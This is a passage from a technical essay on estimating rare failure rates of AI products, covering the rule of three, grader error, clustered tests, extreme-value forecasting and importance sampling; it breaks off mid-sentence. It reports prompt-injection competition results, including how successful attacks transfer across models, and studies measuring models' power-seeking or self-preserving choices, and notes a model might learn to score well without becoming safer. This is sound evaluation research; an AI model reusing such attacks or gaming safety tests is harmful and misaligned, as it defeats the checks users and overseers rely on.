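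It would be a mistake to conclude that such rates are useless. Real attackers have limited time, money and chances, and a rate per attempt shows what those limits are worth. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n.

That is about 5% for 10 attempts and 39% for 100. A vendor that can detect and block an attacker after ten attempts therefore reduces the chance of a successful attack, even though its model is still vulnerable. In the competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which gives this kind of calculation some support. But the chance of success varied by scenario. In 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

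Defenses can also increase the effort a successful attack takes. The training method in *SecPO* did this while cutting attack success about tenfold. Many real attackers know less than the competitors, who could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Someone who hides an instruction in a job application may get one try and never see the result. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, though a more skilled attacker could exceed them.

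Limiting attempts against one customer does not stop an attacker from practicing elsewhere, though how much that helps depends on the model used for practice. None of the selected attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, which anyone can download, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. But attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so once someone has found a successful attack, others can reuse it with very little effort.

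## What a test with no failures proves

A vendor can get the right mix of test inputs by drawing them at random from real uploads. Premise 3 is that the test will still be too small to rule out failures that matter in deployment. How large the test must be depends on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Let the vendor test n independent inputs from the deployment distribution, with one output each and a grader that makes no mistakes. If the failure rate is F, the chance that no output fails is

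(1 − F)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 1 test in 20 would come out clean. Setting (1 − F)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F, so

upper bound on F ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and advised using it only when n is above 30.

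When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of results. After 1,000 clean results, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uploads. The vendor would need about 300,000 clean results to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a test would find no failures at various true failure rates. The two smaller test sizes in the table match the sizes of public sets of AI safety test prompts.

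| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures both to defend small tests and to criticize them. If a product fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean results multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If it fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, the same results multiply the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3. So premise 3 is true only of rare failures.

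A larger test also makes a wrong mix more misleading. In the example of portraits and scans, 1,000 photos with no failures gave a bound of 0.3%, which happened to be above the deployment rate of 0.15%. With 10,000 photos in the same mix, the vendor would still have about a one in three chance of seeing no failures, and the bound would then be 0.03%, a fifth of the true deployment rate.

The rule also applies only to a single test. A vendor that finds a failure, repairs it and runs the same photos again will eventually get a clean result, because it has adapted the product to those photos. Even with new photos each time, a product that fails on 0.3% of photos has about a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten 1,000-photo tests without a failure.

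### Adding prior beliefs

It is tempting to read the rule of three as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/n. That statement requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the vendor believed about F before the test. The simplest prior is uniform, so that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean results, Bayes' rule gives

chance that F is above u = (1 − u)^(n+1).

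Setting this to 5% gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as before. The average of F under these updated beliefs is 1/(n + 2), so after 1,000 clean results the vendor should expect about 1,000 failures in a million uploads. The chance that m further uploads all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about 0.1% for a million uploads after the same 1,000 clean results.

A uniform prior is hard to defend because it assigns equal probability to failure rates above and below 50%. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give different answers. For example, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, which lowers the bound from 0.30% to 0.19% after 1,000 tests with no failures.

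*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) therefore recommends combining the test result with what is already known. In its example, an injection that makes medical scans clearer causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new version has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new version's rate. If doctors had expected the new version to be about as safe as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, the upper bound after the same 167 patients would be 0.11%. Most of that reassurance comes from the doctors' earlier expectation, so it is only as reliable as their reasons for thinking the two versions similar.

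### Many outputs from few photos

A vendor with few photos learns little about other photos by running each one many times, because a photo that has produced 49 good outputs will probably produce a good one on the 50th run.

With n photos and m outputs from each, the effective sample size is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between failures in two outputs from the same photo. If ρ is 0, every output counts in full. If ρ is 1, each photo counts once, however often the vendor runs it. The correlation is itself a measure of premise 1, because

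ρ = (variance of p(x) between inputs) / (F · (1 − F)).

With 100 photos, 50 outputs per photo and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between outputs from the same photo, the 5,000 outputs count as 5,000/15.7, or about 318, independent outputs. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate instead of 0.06%. More runs per photo would hardly help, since the effective sample size can't exceed the number of photos divided by ρ, which here is 333.

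Suppose, for example, that bad photos fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail. If bad photos are rare, ρ is about 0.3. Fifty runs on a bad photo would almost certainly produce a failure, so a test with no failures shows that none of the vendor's 100 photos is bad. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all uploads could still be bad, which would mean an overall failure rate of up to 0.9% (30% of 3%).

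The formula comes from the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that it is only approximate for tests with no failures. If p(x) instead follows a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is about 0.4%. Either way, testing 5,000 photos once each would give a far tighter bound than testing 100 photos 50 times each.

Experiments with text prompts confirm that failures cluster. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models failed in 14.4% of outputs on average, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures in three runs. If every pair had failed at the average rate, only about 63% would have shown no failures. Repeated runs still help for judging a single input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that one output from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 outputs for 92.5% of prompts, and that using three outputs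 raised this to 95%.

Test reports don't always make clear what they count. Kaur describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to at least one response that graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, so the rate per prompt was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

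Different inputs can also be related. If 1,000 test scans come from 40 family albums, with 25 from each and a correlation of 0.1 within an album, they count as about 294 independent scans. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard error that accounts for such clusters. When a test has no failures, however, every score is the same and this standard error is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the vendor knows the failure rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of intervals on small clustered tests, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters was as reliable as it was supposed to be.

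### Each stratum needs its own sample

A test of 1,000 photos with no failures is weak evidence about a type of photo that made up only 20 of them. If those 20 were scans, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate for scans is 14%. If scans make up 30% of uploads, as in the earlier example, they alone could cause about 42,000 failures in a million uploads without contradicting the test result.

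To show that each of ten strata has a failure rate below 0.3%, the vendor needs to test about 1,000 photos from each without a failure. But if each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could be about 40%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the vendor would have to replace the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3 and test nearly 1,800 photos per stratum, again without a failure.

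Finding common failures takes far fewer photos. Thirty photos from a stratum have about a 96% chance of exposing a failure that happens 10% of the time. Most of the portrait services that Moazzam tested replaced the hijab with invented hair. Those vendors lacked photos from the right stratum, and a handful would have been enough to find the problem.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

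share of outputs flagged = s · F + f · (1 − F).

Suppose 1 output in 100,000 fails, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 good output in 1,000. A million outputs contain 10 failures and produce about 1,000 false flags, so about 99% of the flags are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a milder case from content moderation. When 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

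If the vendor knows s and f, it can solve the equation for F:

F = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as graders. When failures are very rare, the estimator requires an impractically precise value of f. In the example, the grader flags 0.101% of outputs. If f is 0.1%, the estimate is correct at 0.001%, but if the vendor mistakenly believes that f is 0.09%, the estimate is 0.011%, which is 11 times too high. Measuring f with a standard error as small as the failure rate would take about 10 million outputs known to be good.

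Checking the flags by hand takes much less work. People can look at the roughly 1,010 flagged pictures, and if they judge them correctly, the false flags take time to check but don't distort the result.

Asking the same model to grade each output again adds little evidence, because a grader that misjudges a picture once will usually misjudge it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts counted as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

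A vendor also shouldn't dismiss a flag just because most flags are false. Winkler and colleagues describe one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% with their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate but 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound, so the more cautious error rate made the danger to her look smaller.

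Hand-checking flags also doesn't reveal failures that the grader misses, which are the main concern in a clean test. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that graded conversations between customers and AI agents in a working product, and found that it missed about four in five defects. If a grader is known to catch a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(s · n). With s at 0.2, a clean test of 1,000 outputs gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. The test gives no bound unless someone has measured s.

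### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

In the early 1990s, engineers debated whether testing could show that aircraft software was safe enough. Two 1993 papers argued that it could not: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

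Littlewood and Strigini start with civil aircraft systems, which had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The next premise is that software fails unpredictably as inputs arrive. A program always contains the same faults, but its inputs come from its surroundings, and only some inputs trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input, which leads to the same formula as the rule of three. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take about 10 billion hours to appear on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

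A test with no failures is weak evidence of reliability if it is much shorter than the system's required lifetime. Littlewood and Strigini show that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no useful prior beliefs should give it only even odds of running for as long again without failing.

The remaining premise is that indirect methods don't make up for the limits of testing. Engineers can repair each fault they find and use a model to extrapolate the improvement, but frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to one experimental program and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

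Engineers can also write several versions of a program and decide the output by vote, which would work very well if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version, which is another form of premise 1.

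### Evidence from design and earlier versions

Besides test results, engineers have evidence from how they designed the system and how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but think it usually helps too little. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand can give the next product only an 11/12 chance of success. In another of their examples, an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure can give the system even odds of lasting a million hours only if they thought the odds were nearly even before the test.

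Later work has made the reply more rigorous. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, then derive the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that researchers have used this method for systems that replace an older one and appear to improve on it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended these worst-case calculations to predictions of failure-free operation.

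An earlier version's failure rate can help a vendor interpret a clean test of a new one. Suppose that a photo tool failed on 1 upload in 100,000. The vendor is 90% sure that a new version is equally good, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails on 1 in 1,000. Before any test, the expected number of failures in a million uploads is about 109. After 1,000 clean results, the chance that the new version is worse falls to 4%, and the expected number of failures falls to about 49. The rule of three alone gives an upper limit of 3,000. But a vendor that was only 50% sure at the start should still expect about 280 failures after the same test, so the estimate depends heavily on the vendor's initial confidence, which the test did not check.

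### What carries over to generative models

The same arithmetic applies to a photo restorer and an autopilot, but the photo restorer's requirement is usually less strict. A vendor that wants to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 needs 300,000 restorations without a bad one, which a computer can produce in a reasonable time. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly, and many generative products resemble these more than flight controls.

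In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For a generative model, the hard part is getting 300,000 representative photos and a grader that can be trusted on all of them. Extrapolating from the riskiest test inputs can reduce the number of photos needed, and a staged rollout supplies real uploads but exposes some users to failures.

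A vendor might use a second model to check the first, but as with the voting programs, their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a tiny, blurred face gives both models little information. The vendor can measure how often both models get the same input wrong, but a small test will not reveal these shared errors if they are rare.

Evidence from design is harder to apply to AI models. Engineers can sometimes argue that a short, simple program contains no faults, but that argument is implausible for a model that sometimes invents faces. Earlier versions are also less informative when retraining can change the model's behavior on every kind of input at once. The vendor can still apply the older methods to the ordinary software around the model. For example, a few lines of code that reject blank pictures before they reach the model are easy to check, and if they work, the failure rate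 on blank uploads no longer depends on the model.

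## Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest test inputs

A test that records only whether each output failed misses how likely each input was to cause a failure, which the vendor could measure. Two photos may both pass, although one would fail once in 50 runs and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences to forecast failures in a deployment far larger than the test. They find the test inputs with the highest chance of failure, p(x), measure how quickly p(x) rises toward the riskiest of them, and assume that the pattern continues among untested inputs. If the assumption holds, a vendor can learn much more about a large deployment from a small test than premise 3 suggests.

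### The forecast step by step

1. Estimate p(x) for each test input. The tester can run the input many times or, with a language model, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular output.
2. Convert each estimate into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rank fraction, the approximate share of inputs that score at least as high. With 1,000 test inputs, the rank fraction is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
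4. Extend the line to a rank fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The double logarithm allows a straight line to be extended without predicting a probability above 1. As p goes from 0 to 1, ψ goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every point on a line through the scores corresponds to a valid probability, however far the line rises.

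Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. The fitted line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores. The riskiest of n inputs should have roughly the score that one input in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues write log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026).

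Converting the score back gives −log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1% of test inputs have a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

| Number of inputs | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest |
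|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts. Simply extrapolating the 100-fold rise in p between the first two rows would give 1% for 10,000 inputs and 100% for 100,000.

The same numbers show the sign error. They give a line with a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. With those values, the printed formula puts p for the riskiest of 100 inputs at about 99%, but the test found it to be one in a million.

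### Why the points should lie on a line

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) traces the field to Leonard Tippett, who studied cotton threads and saw that a thread's strength depended on its weakest fibers.

Averages of many independent measurements tend toward a normal distribution, whatever the individual measurements look like. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the maxima of such measurements tend toward a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution after rescaling.

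If the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance that it exceeds ψ is

1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. For high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small, the whole expression is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −ψ/β + μ/β, a straight line with slope −1/β. The scores of individual inputs have a tail with the same slope and a different value of b.

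This also explains why the method leaves out most of the test scores. The theory describes only the tail, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the theory's estimators use only a small part of the sample. A line fitted to all 1,000 scores would mostly describe ordinary inputs.

It is less clear why the scores should follow a Gumbel distribution rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy to training language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization. They present this as intuition and rely mainly on whether the forecasts work.

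Even a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line all the way to deployment size. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the maxima of normally distributed scores tend toward a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of S curves. The forecast will usually be too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. If scores have a ceiling, the line continues past it.

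### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p(x) among the n deployment inputs. In the invented example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 inputs.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of inputs whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The forecaster finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold, and the share is 1/n. In the example, about 1 input in 51,000 has a p(x) above 1%.
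- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the system produces one output from each of the n inputs. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

If the line in the example holds beyond the test, aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 inputs and 73% for a million. Aggregate risk is higher than worst-query risk because small values of p(x) add up over many inputs. Jones and colleagues also found cases where aggregate risk was high even though no single query was especially dangerous.

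For a photo tool, aggregate risk is usually more useful than worst-query risk because it depends on the failure rate F. Averaged over possible sets of n uploads, it equals 1 − (1 − F)^n. Worst-query risk matters more for attacks.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. A failure was a particular sentence, or a keyword in it, that gave away useful information. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of such an output without waiting for the model to produce it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the base models behind them.

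For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolated from that, which they call the log-normal method. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors, so a tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 47-fold | 235-fold |
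| Behavior frequency, dangerous information | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

Forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 47-fold, so some of the other forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a vendor, and the line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

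When the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from about 100-fold to about 20-fold, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. The researchers also forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The rows on misaligned choices come from a different experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. This is closer to ordinary use because the prompts were not written to cause trouble. Both methods had small errors in worst-query risk, and they did about equally well when the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten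 questions at a time.

The forecasts also helped the researchers decide whether to search for failures with a cheap model that could write many attacks or an expensive one that could write fewer but better attacks. The forecasts were right about which option was more effective 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

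Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when they assumed that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test query. When no test query had a p(x) above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time. These deployments contained at most 10,000 queries, so the extrapolation was shorter than in the larger experiment.

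All the inputs in these experiments were text written by language models. The deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, because the researchers needed to know the actual results to check their forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested this.

### When the test lacks the risky kind of input

In each of these experiments, the test and deployment inputs came from the same source, so the results are evidence about premise 3 but not premise 2. Jones and colleagues suggest getting representative inputs from past queries or a small beta test, but acknowledge that use changes over time and that attackers adapt.

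Suppose the vendor in the portraits and scans example can measure p(x) exactly, and that it is 1 in 100,000 for every portrait and 1 in 200 for every scan. In a test of 1,000 portraits, the ten highest scores would all be equal. With no upward trend to extend, the vendor would predict a worst-query risk of 1 in 100,000 for any number of uploads, but the first scan a customer uploads would be 500 times as risky. Real portraits would vary in risk, so the line would have a slope, but that slope would contain no information about scans.

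If 20 of the 1,000 test photos are scans, the ten riskiest are all scans, and the forecast of worst-query risk is correct even though scans are much more common in deployment. The estimated number of failures is still about 14 times too low, as in the original example.

Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction for such changes in proportion. If inputs scoring above any high threshold are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the vendor can make the forecast for ρ · n inputs instead of n. With the 15-fold difference for scans, the table's 1.7% forecast for 100,000 inputs would become 7.9%. The correction doesn't work for a kind of input that the test leaves out, because no finite ρ is large enough.

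A representative test can also miss a rare kind of input, such as blank uploads, by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum call the resulting error the occupancy term. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still differ enormously in their riskiest inputs. So if a vendor finds that its test photos are similar to uploads on average, that doesn't show the forecast will work.

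### Later tests and criticisms

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and its creators had marked them as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the 11 models. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

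Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and larger tests gave different results. For one model and a similar measure of offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Each deployment was ten times the size of its test. A vendor therefore can't assume that forecasts will always err on the safe side, or that more test inputs will steadily reduce the error.

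The fitting procedure causes part of the tendency to overestimate. It assigns fixed rank fractions to the top scores, but the highest score in a random sample is on average rarer than its assigned fraction implies, so the forecast usually rises too quickly with n. With 44 test inputs and 891 in deployment, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large, even if the true tail were perfectly straight. Different rank fractions can remove this bias but not the random error from relying on ten points.

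Another criticism concerns how to measure p(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) object to using one handwritten sentence to stand in for all harmful answers. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer by changing how they drew samples, then used the results to predict worst-query risk on other queries. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so rewordings of the same question would have appeared in both the test and deployment sets. The deployment set was also only about twice the size of the test set.

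Their work also shows that small changes to a question can greatly affect p(x). One model had an estimated 0.02% probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 45% probability for the riskiest of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. A test that uses only one wording of each question could miss most of the risk.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect the collection of prompts more than the model. In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from a single set of instructions, which may have made the range of risks unusually smooth. Real uploads come from many kinds of people and devices. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that estimates of rare failures such as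 endlessly long answers varied substantially between prompt distributions, even for the same model. A vendor would therefore have to fit a new line for each mix of inputs.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make models easier to forecast rather than improve the forecast itself. They repeatedly split training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. When a small language model had to keep a password secret in a game, this training reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version left replies almost unchanged and reduced the squared error about threefold. The training requires many inputs like those in deployment, and a model might learn to score well without becoming safer.

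### Using the forecast for photos and recordings

No one appears to have published a use of this forecast on image or audio products. Schwarzer and Niekum believe they were the first to apply it to anything other than a language model's behavior, and their example was a simulated agent crossing a grid with traps.

The main obstacle is measuring p(x). The probability of a given sentence can be computed from a language model, but a restored face can be wrong in countless ways, so the vendor of a photo tool would have to restore each picture many times and grade the results. A picture with no failures in 500 runs has an estimated p(x) of zero and no usable score. The vendor would need at least ten pictures with at least one failure each, so when p(x) is estimated from repeated runs, the method can't produce a forecast from a test in which every run succeeded.

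If the tool has no randomness, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the vendor has nothing to extrapolate. The vendor would need some other continuous measure of how close a picture came to causing a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum did this for their agent by measuring how far its result fell short of the best possible one.

Chance alone can also make the highest estimates appear to follow a line. Suppose a vendor runs each of 1,000 photos 100 times, and every photo has the same p(x) of 0.1%. About five photos will fail twice and about 90 will fail once, so the top ten estimates will be roughly five of 2% and five of 1%. Extending a line through those ten points gives a forecast worst-query risk of about 18% for 100,000 uploads, when the true figure is 0.1%. To avoid this, the vendor can rerun the photos that appear riskiest and use only the new results. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort in a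 similar way, by stopping tests early on inputs unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

Repeated runs don't remove a grader's consistent mistakes. But only ten photos determine the line, so people can check every failure reported for those photos by hand.

The forecast is more useful to a vendor with plenty of computing power but only 1,000 representative photos than to one with 500,000. Restoring 1,000 photos 500 times each takes as many restorations as restoring 500,000 photos once each. If none of those 500,000 photos failed, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 6 in a million on the failure rate, without any assumption about the shape of the tail.

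## Estimating rare failures by steering the sampling

The extreme-value forecast assumes a straight line continues beyond the test. Other methods make rare failures happen more often so testers can observe them, then correct the estimate for the increase.

The alternative is direct sampling, which means running the system n times and counting the failures. If a failure has probability P and the runs are independent, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by P) is

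√((1 − P) / (n · P)).

To measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, a tester needs about 10 million runs.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a tool summarizes contracts, and its vendor wants to know p(x) for one particular contract. Let π(o) be the probability that the tool writes the summary o. Instead of running the tool itself, the vendor runs a proposal, a modified version that makes more mistakes and writes o with probability q(o). Each failure then counts as π(o)/q(o), its weight, instead of as 1. With B(o) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n summaries is

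estimate of p(x) = (1/n) · Σ B(oᵢ) · π(oᵢ)/q(oᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals p(x). The proposal writes o with probability q(o), which cancels the q(o) in the weight:

Σ q(o) · B(o) · π(o)/q(o) = Σ B(o) · π(o) = p(x).

The cancellation requires that the proposal can produce every failure that the real tool can.

Suppose p(x) is 1 in 100,000 and the proposal produces faulty summaries half the time, making each one 50,000 times as likely as before. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00002, and 1,000 runs give a relative error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about 100 million runs to reach the same relative error.

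The method can also give badly wrong estimates. Suppose half of the real tool's failures are wrong dates and the other half are missing exceptions, so each kind has a probability of 1 in 200,000. The proposal produces a wrong date in half of its runs, but omits an exception only once in a million runs. A wrong date then has a weight of 0.00001 and a missing exception a weight of 5. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 runs, no exception is omitted, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining 0.1%, a single missing exception raises the estimate to 0.5%, which is 500 times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, although none of the individual tests gives the right answer.

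Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. χ² is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor. Both proposals in the example fail half the time, but the uneven one has a relative error of about 1,600%, compared with 1,000% for running the unmodified tool 1,000 times. The vendor would probably not notice this error, because nearly every repetition of the test would give the same wrong answer.

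Grader mistakes also matter more. Even with the good proposal, the 500 or so correct summaries in the test have an average weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by about 0.2 percentage points, to roughly 200 times the true value. People who check the flags by hand should therefore start with the ones with the largest weights.

### Splitting

Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of likelier steps. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to failing, such as the difference between a restored face and the original. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₖ are increasing levels of the score s, and a failure means reaching Lₖ, then

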